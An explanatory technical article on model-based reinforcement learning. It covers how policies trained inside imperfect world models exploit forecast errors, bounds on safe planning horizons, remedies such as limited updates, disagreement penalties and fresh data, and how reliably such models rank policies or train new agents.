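The ramp's forecast was already 21 too high, but the error did no harm until the owner used the forecasts to choose a new policy. An update moves the policy towards options with high forecasts. Off the path, there are no data to keep the forecasts accurate, so some are too low and others too high, and the update favours those that are too high. One forecast above that of the current route is enough to change the policy. If a robot had 100 untried options, each with an independent 2% chance of such a forecast, there would be an 87% chance that at least one had it.

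The same thing happens over many steps in the example from Delgrange and colleagues where the model assigns a reward of 20 to part of a region that the old policy almost never enters. The old policy's usual route leads to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step. The best policy according to the model no longer takes that route and always chooses the rare action that leads into the region. In reality, every action there has a negative reward.

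### When a harmless simplification becomes harmful

An update can also cause harm by changing which details matter. In a second example from Delgrange and colleagues, the agent compresses what it sees and treats two different states as one. Suppose it reaches the common state nine times in ten and the rare one otherwise. A safe action has about the same value in both, so merging the states does no harm as long as the policy takes that action. A second action yields 2 in the common state and −20 in the rare one.

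An agent that occasionally tries the second action will usually see it pay 2. If it then switches to that action without learning to tell the states apart, its average payoff is

$$0.9\times 2+0.1\times(-20)=-0.2.$$

The best policy takes the second action in the common state and the safe one in the rare state, but an agent that can't distinguish the states can't follow it. Merging them was a sensible use of limited capacity for the old policy, much as Grimm and colleagues recommend, but after the update the agent needed to tell them apart.

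### Why almost any wrong model can mislead an update

In both of these examples someone has placed the error where it does the most damage. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that the problem is much more general. In symbols, model exploitation means that there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad \widehat J(\pi')>\widehat J(\pi).$$

The theorem concerns models that know the rewards but may be wrong about transitions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that such a pair of policies exists whenever three conditions hold:

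- Neither the model nor the real environment is trivial, meaning that neither gives every policy the same return.
- The two are not equivalent, meaning that they don't rank all the policies in the same order.
- The set of available policies contains an open set. In other words, it includes some policy together with every sufficiently small change to that policy's action probabilities.

The reason lies in the gradients of the two returns, which give the rate at which each return changes as the action probabilities change. Suppose the robot with the original model chooses at random among its four options. Moving one percentage point of probability from going home to the right corridor raises the real return by 0.07, because the right corridor really pays 7 more. It lowers the modelled return by 0.01, because the model puts the right corridor 1 below going home. The policies before and after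 the move are therefore ranked one way by the model and the other way in reality. (Here the error is in the payoffs, but the argument about gradients is the same.)

In general, if the gradients of the return in the model and in reality point in different directions at some policy, a small change to that policy can raise one return and lower the other. If they point in the same direction at every policy, no such change exists. The proof shows that the model and reality must then rank all policies identically, which is the equivalence the theorem excludes.

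The theorem doesn't apply to a single fixed policy because an inversion requires two policies. It does apply once training by gradient steps makes a continuous range of policies available. The policies in the open set also give every action some probability, so no state-action pair is strictly off-path for them. Restricting the search to good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem still applies to the set of all policies within a given margin of the best one, however small the margin. It also applies to policies that are almost deterministic.

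The theorem doesn't establish that training will find an inversion or that the inversion will be large enough to matter. In the robot's case, the move the model gets wrong changes the modelled return by only a hundredth. A designer may reasonably ignore such cases and worry only about confident mistakes.

### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

For this purpose, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance $\varepsilon$. An inversion counts only if the real returns of the two policies differ by more than $\varepsilon$ and the modelled returns differ by more than $\varepsilon$ the other way. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action. No inversion beyond the tolerance can then occur as long as the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

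$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With a tolerance of 1, this simplifies to $1+1/\sqrt{\delta}$.

| Largest model error $\delta$ | Safe horizon in steps | Highest safe $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Making the model a hundred times more accurate, from 0.01 to 0.0001, extends the safe horizon only about ninefold.

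The last row matters most for off-path errors, because $\delta$ is a maximum over all state-action pairs, including those no policy has visited. Suppose a model misplaces at most 0.0001 of the probability everywhere the robot has been, but at one untried pair it predicts a next state that never occurs. That one pair makes $\delta$ equal to 1 and reduces the guaranteed horizon from 101 steps to 2.

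For a fixed policy, such a worst-case measure is stricter than necessary, as it was in the simulation lemma. It makes more sense for an unrestricted update, because we don't know beforehand which state-action pairs the new policy will visit. The formula is also tight, so any longer horizon is unsafe for some model with the same $\delta$. For a particular model, though, the worst inversion may be far smaller than the formula allows.

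### What happens in trained models

Ariq and Ahmad tested updates of this kind on two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker. For each task, they gave ten trained policies 500 more gradient steps each against a frozen model. On average, the real return fell by 22.4 for the cheetah and 28.5 for the walker. One cheetah policy's real return fell from 328.8 to 150.0, while its score in the model rose from 371.6 to 372.9.

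That policy, which looks like a textbook case of exploitation, wasn't typical. The average score in the model also fell, by 4.6 for the cheetah and 17.5 for the walker, or about a fifth of the cheetah's real loss and three fifths of the walker's. Ariq and Ahmad call this a model-blind collapse, because most of the damage didn't come from the optimiser driving up a false forecast. In 30% of cheetah cases and 20% of walker cases, the model was wrong about whether the update had helped, although the same models had ranked the original policies well. With two or four real test runs as audits, the researchers' statistical test detected none of these reversals. With eight, it detected two thirds of those for the cheetah and still none for the walker.

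Some policies trained with a model show little gap between predicted and actual returns. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only minor differences on Acrobot Swingup, and suggests that a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step kept them small.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a larger scale, using a robot policy and a video world model. The policy turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It first learns by imitating demonstrations, then trains further inside the video model, which predicts the next frames from the robot's actions. A small classifier gives a reward if the generated frames show the finished task, so an error in the video can earn a reward. In one example, the generated frames show a successful grasp, but the same actions fail when the robot carries them out.

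Most of the experiments used a conventional simulator called LIBERO in place of reality. During training in a frozen video model, the policy's success rate in imagined rollouts could keep rising while its success rate in LIBERO lagged behind. One would expect this widening gap as the policy moves away from the data.

But the training still helped. On two groups of LIBERO tasks, a policy that had only imitated one demonstration per task succeeded 50.0% of the time, and 75.8% after training in a video model built solely from its own attempts. One likely reason is that a policy that fails half the time makes many different mistakes, so the model has data on much of what a somewhat better policy will do. This result is compatible with the exploitability theorem, which guarantees only that some updates will mislead.

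### Staying close to the data

The most direct response is to limit how far the policy can move in one update. Delgrange and colleagues require that, in every state, the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one stays between $2-C$ and $C$, where $C$ is slightly above 1, and that the new policy takes no action that the old one never took.

If $D$ is the largest ratio and is below $1/\gamma$, the error in the model's forecast for the new policy $\pi'$ is at most

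$$\big|J(\pi')-\widehat J(\pi')\big|\le T\times\frac{\ell_R/\gamma+K\,\ell_P}{1/D-\gamma}.$$

Here $T$ is the average length of an episode under the old policy, $\ell_R$ and $\ell_P$ are the model's average reward and transition errors on the old policy's path, and $K$ reflects how steeply the model's values change between nearby states. Unlike $\delta$ in the safe-horizon formula, these errors are averages over places the old policy actually visits, so an engineer can estimate them from existing data. (The result also assumes that $\gamma$ is above one half and that the model's transitions vary smoothly enough.)

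Take $\gamma=0.9$, episodes of 10 steps, an average reward error of 0.01 and no transition error.

| Largest ratio $D$ | Bound on the forecast error |
|---|---|
| 1.00 (no change) | 1.1 |
| 1.05 | 2.1 |
| 1.10 | 12.2 |

The bound grows without limit as the ratio approaches $1/0.9\approx1.11$. An update is guaranteed to be a real improvement only if its predicted gain exceeds the sum of the bounds for the new and old policies. At a ratio of 1.05, that sum is 3.2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an update this small can gain at most 2.5, so the guarantee never applies. If the model error were a tenth as large, the threshold would fall to 0.32, which some updates could reach.

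Under the guarantee, strictly off-path actions stay off the path. A robot that never takes the ramp will not start taking it, whatever the model predicts. The same rule also prevents it from ever trying the right corridor, so its regret stays at 4.

If the robot already takes the ramp on 1% of trips, small updates help only if the owner collects new data between them. At $\gamma=0.9$, one update could raise that probability by a tenth, to 1.1%. If the owner keeps updating inside a frozen model that predicts a payoff of 9 for the ramp, 41 such increases bring the probability to about 50%. The guarantee covers only the first step, because each step requires the model's average errors on the path of the policy being updated. If the owner collected new trips after each step, those errors would soon reflect the ramp's actual payoff of −20.

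Delgrange and colleagues also built a maze based on the two merged states. Standard PPO merged the states and chose the safe action, earning a return of about 4.8. Their method, which combines limited updates with training the model, kept the states apart and earned about 8. It also outperformed PPO across 57 Atari games. In those experiments, however, the policy learned from real experience, and the model mainly improved the agent's representation of what it saw. A variant that updated the policy on imagined trajectories made progress in several games, but its median score was below those of the standard methods.

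Starting each imagined rollout at a recorded state near the difficult part of the task also helps it stay close to the data, because the model has fewer steps in which to go wrong. When Jiang and colleagues removed this feature from their full method, average success on the two groups of tasks fell from 82.5% to 79.7%. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to longer tasks by training each stage separately from recorded starting points. On a real robot that packs a phone in four stages, success rose from 30% to 75%.

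### Penalising doubtful predictions

Small updates restrict the policy everywhere, including where the model is accurate. A more selective remedy is to train several models on the same data and lower the reward wherever they disagree:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\widehat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ measures the disagreement and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose five models all predict 6 for the left corridor, but 21, 15, 9, 3 and −3 for the ramp. The ramp's average forecast is 9 and the standard deviation is about 9.5. With a penalty of one standard deviation, the ramp scores −0.5 and the robot stays in the left corridor.

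If all five models had drifted to 9, their forecasts would match, so there would be no penalty and the robot would take the ramp. The penalty can only lower forecasts, so it also makes the right corridor look even worse. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) makes the general point that such caution reduces exploration and generalisation.

Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, use disagreement to discard imagined rollouts instead of penalising them. They add five small predictors to DreamerV3 and measure how much the predictors disagree about each imagined state. Disagreement normally grows as a rollout gets longer, so they flag a state only if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the average for that depth. The policy doesn't learn from a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged. In a simulated highway-driving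 task, the resulting agent earned an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for the original DreamerV3.

The method also gave the agent a bonus for visiting states where the predictors disagreed, so it collected real data where there was reason to distrust its imagined rollouts. The filter and the bonus each improved on DreamerV3 separately, and the combination did best.

Besides disagreement between models, another possible warning sign is a mismatch between generated video and the actions that were supposed to produce it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a separate network to check for this mismatch. The network gives each eight-frame clip a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1, and the reward $R$ becomes $(1-\alpha H)R$. An apparent success in a clip that scores 0.8 then counts for 0.76 instead of 1 when $\alpha=0.3$, and for 0.2 when $\alpha=1$.

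On 50 clips labelled by people, the network scored a hallucinated clip higher than an accurate one 94% of the time. A measure of image quality was right only 31% of the time, worse than guessing, so a sharp picture is no evidence of an accurate prediction.

The effect on the policies was more modest. Chen and colleagues trained the video model once and then froze it. Training the policy inside it with hallucination scores raised average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks from 48.7% to 63.7%, but the same training without the scores reached 60.9%. The scores raised success by 8.0 points in one group and 2.6 in another, but lowered it by 2.4 in the third. With a stronger penalty ($\alpha=1$), they raised success in the third group by 2.2 points. On a real humanoid robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for an earlier method without the scores and 27 before any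 training in the model. The three-trial difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, recommends allowing policy updates only where the model has adequate support, but adds that passing this check doesn't establish a real gain. Establishing one requires running the new policy.

### Collecting fresh data

Running the new policy also produces data from its own path. Jiang and colleagues measured how much those data help by comparing three training sets for the video model.

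| Data for the video model | Average success of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| 1,500 runs of the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 runs of the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 runs of the original policy, then 1,000 of the updated one | 82.5% |

A thousand runs of the updated policy added 6.7 points, compared with 1.7 for a thousand more runs of the original policy. After this one refresh of the model, success in imagined rollouts matched success in LIBERO more closely. The method doesn't need constant real-world practice, since the model stays frozen while the policy trains before and after the refresh.

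The full method also raised average success over three tasks on physical robots, from 51.1% to 80.0% on one arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on another, less precise one, with 30 trials per task.

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) use exploitation to find errors in a world model. They train policies from scratch inside the model and look for those that earn high rewards by exploiting its mistakes. They then run these policies on the real robot and retrain the model on the recorded data. For a humanoid that lifts a box by its handle, seven rounds of this process supplied 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of training data. The approach is more suitable when an exploit might make the robot fumble a box than when it sends the robot up a ramp with a penalty of 20.

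Where real trials are too dangerous or expensive, human judgement may replace some of them. In the method of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, a person picks the more physically realistic of two imagined rollouts, and training then makes the model more likely to generate that rollout. Disagreement within an ensemble of models determines where the questions start. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions started from random places. A program with access to the true rules made the choices instead of a person, and the researchers measured the model's accuracy rather than the returns of policies trained in it.

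Each comparison carries little information. Learning the rules from scratch took around a million comparisons to match what could be learned from 1,000 recorded transitions. People are also better at spotting some errors than others. Anyone can see that a robot shouldn't pass through a wall, but a video of a robot driving up a ramp may look realistic whether the reward for the trip is 9 or −20.

Fresh data from the updated policy do much less to correct underestimates than overestimates. One trip up the ramp would show that the delivery robot's forecast of 9 was too high, but the next update would send the robot back to the left corridor. It would then collect no data from the right corridor, where the forecast would stay too low at 2.

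## Can the model be reused to train a different agent?

Suppose the delivery robot's owner buys a second robot to collect waste paper and wants to train it in the same simulator. The second robot has different goals, perhaps a different body, and starts its trips at the other end of the building. Each difference changes its occupancy. The first robot never enters the right corridor, but the second may need to use it every day, so simulator errors about that corridor that were off-path for the first robot can be on-path for the second.

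A new goal can also expose errors on the first robot's path. The residual in the simulation identity weights transition errors by the values of the next states, and a new goal changes those values. Suppose the left corridor always leads to room A, but the model predicts room A half the time and room B the other half. The first robot earns 6 in either room, so the model's forecast for it is still exact. If the second robot earns 10 in room B and nothing in room A, the model predicts an average of 5 for the left corridor, but the robot gets 0.

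Training a new agent also removes a safeguard against model exploitation. An owner who updates an existing policy can keep it close to the path that the data cover, but a robot that learns from scratch has no such path, so nothing in the training itself limits how much it exploits the model's errors.

### A cheetah that had only run forwards

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration with a simulated cheetah in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*. They trained one world model on data that Dreamer, a forerunner of DreamerV3, collected while practising running forwards. They then trained three new policies inside that model, one each for running backwards, flipping forwards and flipping backwards, without any more practice in the environment. The cheetah's body and the physics had not changed, but the new policies failed, scoring about the same as policies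 from a model trained on random movements.

A second model learned from Plan2Explore, an agent that explored without any task reward. Policies trained in this model did well on all four tasks and beat those from the first model on the three new ones.

Plan2Explore uses disagreement within an ensemble, like the penalty for doubtful predictions, but treats it as a reward. Five small networks predict a summary of the next image, and the explorer's reward is the variance of their predictions $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ around the mean $\bar\mu$:

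$$D(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\big)^2.$$

If the networks instead predicted payoffs, as in the earlier example of five models, the explorer would get a reward of 90 for driving up the ramp and none for going left. After enough visits to a place, the networks' predictions converge and the reward fades, even if the outcome there is random, because all the networks learn the same average.

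This breadth reduced performance only slightly. Across 20 simulated control tasks, Sekar and colleagues found that policies trained after reward-free exploration performed nearly as well as Dreamer agents that had received the task's reward throughout.

### Preparing for an unknown task

How accurate does a model have to be if nobody knows the next task? Rigter and colleagues answer this with a bound on regret. Let $e(\pi)$ be the average share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states along the policy's path inside the model. If $\widehat\pi$ is the best policy according to the model, $\pi^*$ is the truly best one, and rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, then

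$$J(\pi^*)-J(\widehat\pi)\le\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big[e(\pi^*)+e(\widehat\pi)\big].$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, returns lie between 0 and 10. If both errors are 0.001, regret is at most 0.36.

Both policies depend on the task, so designers can't check these errors before they know it. They can instead use the largest error that any policy could encounter, which gives a bound for every possible reward function:

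$$J(\pi^*)-J(\widehat\pi)\le\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_{\pi}e(\pi).$$

If some policy can reach a region where the model's average error is 0.02, the bound on regret rises to 7.2. At 0.03 the bound exceeds 10 and no longer guarantees anything, even if the model is perfect everywhere else. A future task might reward entering that region, so designers who don't know the task need to reduce the model's worst error.

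This criterion weights an error by the discounted time a policy can spend at the state-action pair where it occurs, unlike the $\delta$ in the safe-horizon formula. With $\gamma=0.9$, a pair that no policy can reach before step 50 accounts for at most 0.5% of discounted time.

Rigter and colleagues built a method called WAKER on this result. It trains one world model on many versions of an environment, such as terrains of different steepness, and repeats these steps:

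1. One time in five, it picks a version at random. Otherwise it favours versions where it estimates the model's error to be high.
2. An exploring policy, by default Plan2Explore, collects data in that version.
3. The world model trains on all the data so far.
4. The exploring policy runs inside the model, and disagreement within an ensemble provides new error estimates.

After training the model for six days, the researchers trained policies for specific tasks inside it and ran each one in 100 random versions of the environment. The table gives average scores on the ten lowest-scoring versions for four of the 14 tasks. Scores are comparable only within a row.

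| Task | Versions chosen at random | WAKER | Hardest version only | WAKER with random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Sorting blocks with a car | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Walking on two legs | 749 | 818 | 543 | 244 |
| Standing on one leg | 662 | 640 | 507 | 9 |

WAKER beat random choice on 13 of the 14 tasks, all but standing on one leg. Collecting data only in the hardest version usually did much worse, which is consistent with the bound, because the model stays inaccurate in the other versions. Choosing the right versions helped little if the agent then acted at random (last column). WAKER's advantage also extended outside the training range. With one more block than in any training environment, the average score on the block tasks was 0.53 with WAKER and 0.33 with random choice.

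The guarantee assumes that designers can find the best policy in the model, and the method relies on disagreement as a proxy for error. The method also requires designers to be able to vary the environment at will, which is easier in a conventional simulator than in an office building. A robot with a different body would need data on what its own actions do.

### What a general agent must know

*General agents contain world models* starts with an agent that can already pursue many goals and examines what it must have learned. Its theorem concerns an agent that sees the full state of a finite environment with fixed rules, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. The agent's goals are sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a fault, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least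 $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

The agent's policy then determines an estimate $\widehat P$ of every transition probability $P$ in the environment, with an error of at most

$$|\widehat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof infers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a door is open with probability $p$ on each attempt. An observer asks a robot to try it 100 times and lets it choose between two goals: finding the door open at most $k$ times, or more than $k$ times. A competent robot picks the likelier goal, so as $k$ increases, it switches from the second goal to the first when $k$ is near $100p$. If it switches at 70, $p$ is about 0.7.

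The table gives the largest possible error for an agent with $\delta=0.1$.

| Longest goal | True probability 0.5 | True probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 sub-goals | 0.24 | 0.047 |
| 101 sub-goals | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 10,001 sub-goals | 0.0075 | 0.0015 |

In the first two rows, the possible error in the rarer transition's probability is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned about that transition at all. Even a very capable agent can be wrong about unlikely outcomes.

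The theorem doesn't apply to myopic agents, which only need to reach the right state immediately after their first action. *General agents contain world models* proves that even a perfect myopic policy puts no limits on any single transition probability. If the robot goes right because that is more likely to lead to its target, its chance of reaching the target could be 90% going right and 80% going left, or 9% and 8%.

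This exception supports the view that off-path errors don't matter for a narrow agent. The delivery robot makes one decision per trip and could make it perfectly without an accurate model. But in that case, its success isn't evidence that its simulator is good enough to train the second robot.

The main theorem supports the opposing view when the goal is to train a general agent. Suppose an agent meets the theorem's standard both in a simulator and in reality, with 101 sub-goals and $\delta=0.1$. Its policy yields a single estimate of each transition probability, which must be within 0.075 of both the simulated value and the real one. The simulator can therefore be off by at most 0.15 for any transition, including those that no earlier robot had tried. If the simulator's error is larger than this for any transition, an agent that meets the standard in the simulator will fall short of it in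 reality.

Many useful agents fall between these cases. An agent with one long task is not myopic, but it lacks the variety of goals that the theorem requires. The proof also doesn't cover agents that see only part of their environment, such as robots with cameras. The requirement that an agent be competent at every goal may matter less. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, a version of the procedure recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

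### Can broader data fill the gaps?

The first cheetah model learned from a single agent practising a single task. Current models trained on recordings of many people may not have the gaps in coverage that come from relying on one agent, so there is good reason to expect reuse to work better than it did in 2020.

A model can also fill some gaps in its training data by generalising. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) tested this in mazes of three by three cells. The training data contained every possible move in mazes with one wall, but only the moves along the route to the goal in certain mazes with two walls. A policy trained on a neural network model's predictions learned the right move in every cell of the two-wall mazes in most of 30 runs, while a policy trained directly on the same data did not.

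The result of a move depends only on the agent's position and whether the next cell contains a wall. The network learned this rule from the one-wall mazes without having it built in. Young and colleagues also prove that, in deterministic environments, learning a model first has no such advantage if any action in any state could lead anywhere. Off-path predictions can be right when unfamiliar places follow the same rules as familiar ones.

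Minecraft, a video game with vast worlds and hundreds of items, is a much larger test. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Its policy first imitated the players and then practised inside the world model, without touching the real game. When tested in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them, compared with 11% for an imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on far more data. It found diamonds in 0.7% of episodes, a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes.

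The model also worked when a person chose the actions. A human player attempted 16 tasks inside it, such as digging a pit and riding a boat, and could complete 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. In the earlier model, a player who had placed a few blocks soon saw large structures that nobody had built.

A further experiment tested whether a model could predict the effects of actions in places it had seen only in video without recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video from all three of Minecraft's dimensions, but included the players' actions only for the Overworld, the ordinary landscape of forests and oceans. They then tested its predictions in the other two, which look very different. On a scale where 0% is a model trained without any actions and 100% is one trained with all of them, the model scored 76% on one measure of image accuracy and 80% on another.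 Video can therefore help train a model even without action data, which most footage lacks. But an earlier model that had seen no video of the Nether, one of those dimensions, made poor predictions there.

These results don't show that an agent with an arbitrary new goal could train in the model. Dreamer 4's 20 training tasks came from events in the recordings, so people had already done them. During practice, a penalty kept the policy close to its imitation of the players, much like the limits on policy updates. The researchers also trained the model's predictions on a representative sample of play rather than the successful recordings selected for imitation, which might have made it predict success too often. The model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and it sometimes changes the items in a player's inventory without cause.

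### From generated worlds to real tasks

Genie 4, which Google announced in October 2026, is broader still. It generates a world from a text description or an image, and users can explore and change that world as it runs. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3.

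Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* presents agent training as a future application and describes the robotics work as early exploration. It gives no success rates for agents trained in these worlds. It says continuous interaction lasts about a minute and warns that details can drift, that interactions between several agents remain difficult, and that the model can't reproduce real locations with perfect accuracy. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* describes giving SIMA, an agent built for virtual environments, goals in worlds generated by Genie 3, though SIMA had only a limited range of actions. This shows that a separate agent can act in a generated world, but not that what it learns there carries over to another.

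Dreamer 4's memory of less than ten seconds may matter less than it seems, because its agent can play for an hour by working through a list of shorter tasks. The short memory is a more serious problem if a task depends on something that went out of view several minutes ago.

These models can generate a wide range of worlds, but the evidence that policies trained in them work on physical robots is narrower. Hafner and colleagues also trained their world model on robot recordings, and people could steer the arm in the generated video to pick up objects or flip a bowl, but this did not involve running a policy on a robot. Jiang and colleagues did run policies on physical robots after training them in a video model, and the policies succeeded substantially more often. Those policies had already learned from demonstrations, so we can't tell from these results how well a model built around one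 agent would train another with new goals.

The second robot's owner needs the simulator to model both how wheels slip on a steep ramp and where this building's corridors lead. Broad video may well teach it about wheel slip, which is much the same in any building. Such video is less likely to show whether the right corridor in this building leads to the waste paper, so a recorded trip down that corridor, by any robot or person, could be more useful than thousands of hours of footage from elsewhere.

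## Can the model be trusted to compare policies it was not built around?

Suppose the delivery robot's owner has several finished policies and wants to install the best one. Running them all in the simulator and picking the one with the highest score is much cheaper than test drives. The policies are fixed and reactive, so the model can't change the reward they actually earn. But each policy follows its own path, so the model's errors may distort some scores more than others and lead the owner to pick the wrong policy.

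The model correctly scores a policy that always goes left at 6, but it scores one that always goes right at 2 when the real payoff is 10. The owner therefore installs the first policy, which is worse.

### When errors cancel

Subtracting the simulation identity for a policy $\mu$ from the one for a policy $\pi$ gives the error in the predicted gap between them:

$$\big[J(\pi)-J(\mu)\big]-\big[\widehat J(\pi)-\widehat J(\mu)\big]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}\,\widehat b^{\pi}-\sum_{s,a}d^{\mu}\,\widehat b^{\mu}\Big).$$

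Only the difference between the two errors affects the ranking. For the robot, the average residual is 0 in the left corridor and 8 in the right. In the model, the left corridor is ahead by 4, but that lead is 8 too high, so the left corridor is actually behind by 4.

If the model had instead underestimated every option by 5, it would have scored the left corridor at 1 and the right one at 5. Both forecasts would be wrong, but the owner would still install the better policy. The ranking also stays correct over many steps if the residual is the same at every state-action pair, because each policy's occupancies add up to one. With $\gamma=0.9$, a residual of 0.5 everywhere makes every forecast too low by 5 and leaves the differences between policies unchanged.

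The bias has to be the same everywhere for the ranking of policies to be reliable. If the model underestimates the reward by 0.5 per step while the robot is moving but not after it has parked, it underestimates the total reward of slow policies more than that of fast ones, and the ranking can change.

Errors that vary from place to place can also cancel if the policies share them. Ariq and Ahmad compare both policies' residuals with a common reference error $c(s,a)$. If the residuals of $\pi$ and $\mu$ stay within $\epsilon_\pi$ and $\epsilon_\mu$ of it, the error in the gap is at most

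$$\frac{\epsilon_\pi+\epsilon_\mu+\mathrm{span}(c)\times\mathrm{TV}(d^\pi,d^\mu)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\mathrm{span}(c)$ is the difference between the largest and smallest values of $c$. TV is the share of discounted time that the two policies spend differently. It ranges from 0, when their occupancies are identical, to 1, when their paths never overlap.

Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, the common error ranges from 0 to 1, both policies' residuals stay within 0.01 of it, and the policies spend 5% of their time differently. Each forecast could be off by about 10, but the gap between the forecasts can be off by at most 0.7. If the model puts one policy ahead by more than 0.7, that policy is better. For the policies that go left and right, TV is 1, so this kind of sharing offers no protection. The bound suggests that close variants of the same policy should be the easiest for a model to rank.

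### Forty-five policies in a frozen model

Ariq and Ahmad tested this on the simulated cheetah and walker from their frozen-model stress test. For each task, they trained policies with three learning algorithms and three random seeds and saved each at five points during training, which gave 45 policies. They scored each policy with 128 rollouts in a frozen model and compared the scores with results from 50 episodes in the original physics simulator, which stood in for reality.

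Agreement, measured by Kendall's $\tau$ (the share of pairs in the correct order minus the share in the wrong order), was 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker, so the model reversed about 19 and 99 of the 990 pairs. The walker results also show that a model can rank policies well without predicting their returns well. The best walker policy actually earned 171.0, but the model predicted no more than 136.5 for any walker policy.

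The results only partly support the idea that close variants of a policy are easiest to rank. For the walker, the model ranked 4.4% of pairs from the same training run in the wrong order, compared with 19.1% of pairs with different seeds. For the cheetah, the model's errors cancelled slightly less when the two policies came from the same run than when they came from different runs.

Picking the best policy is harder than ordering most pairs correctly because, like a planner's search, it favours policies whose scores are too high. When Ariq and Ahmad drew random pools of walker policies, the average regret from picking the policy with the highest model score rose from 0.047 with 8 candidates to 0.083 with 32, on a normalised scale. For the cheetah, regret was close to zero and fell slightly as the pool grew. A larger pool therefore doesn't always increase regret, but it can do so even when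 the rank correlation is high.

### How many real trials would settle it?

The owner could check the model's ranking with a few real trials, called audits. Ariq and Ahmad's method runs two policies from the same starting conditions and records how much each real return differs from the model's prediction. It then corrects the predicted gap between the policies' returns by the average difference between the two errors. If the model's errors tended to be the same for both policies under the same conditions, a few audits would be enough to correct the gap precisely.

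The hoped-for correlation between the two policies' errors was only 0.007 for the cheetah and 0.090 for the walker. Two policies that start in the same state soon go different ways and encounter different model errors. The errors can therefore cancel on average, which preserves the ranking, even though they don't match from trial to trial. Audits would take less work if they did match.

With eight audits, or 64 real episodes in all, the method could certify only 13.2% of choices for the cheetah and none for the walker. With two or four audits, it certified none for either. Part of the reason is the strict standard of proof. After $n$ audits of a pair, the margin of error is

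$$B\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\!\big(2K(K-1)N/\delta\big)}{n}},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible difference between the two policies' errors, $K$ is the number of candidates, $N$ is the maximum number of audits per pair and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a mistake. With eight candidates, eight audits and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is about $1.6B$, which is larger than the largest possible error. Reducing it to a tenth of $B$ would take more than 3,000 audits per pair. Ariq and Ahmad themselves call these intervals too conservative to settle much.

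Audits can still improve a choice without certifying it. For the walker, two audits cut regret from 0.069 to 0.032. Combining the model with two or four audits worked better than a method that used only real trials, but with eight audits that method had lower regret (0.012 against 0.018).

### Robot policies in generated video

Real trials of robot arms are slow and need constant supervision, so researchers have begun to compare robot policies inside video models, usually by success rate. Three things need separate checks: whether the average success rate is right, whether the policies are ranked correctly, and whether they fail in the same way as in reality. In this invented example, each of three models gets one of these wrong.

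| | Policy A succeeds | Policy B succeeds | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 80% | 50% | Drops the object |
| Low scores | 50% | 20% | Drops the object |
| Wrong order | 50% | 80% | Drops the object |
| Wrong failure | 80% | 50% | Reaches for the wrong object |

The model with low scores would still help someone choose between A and B. The model that ranks them in the wrong order has the correct average of 65%, but it would lead someone to choose the worse policy. The model that predicts the wrong failure would lead to the right choice, but engineers who relied on it to improve the policy would work on the wrong problem.

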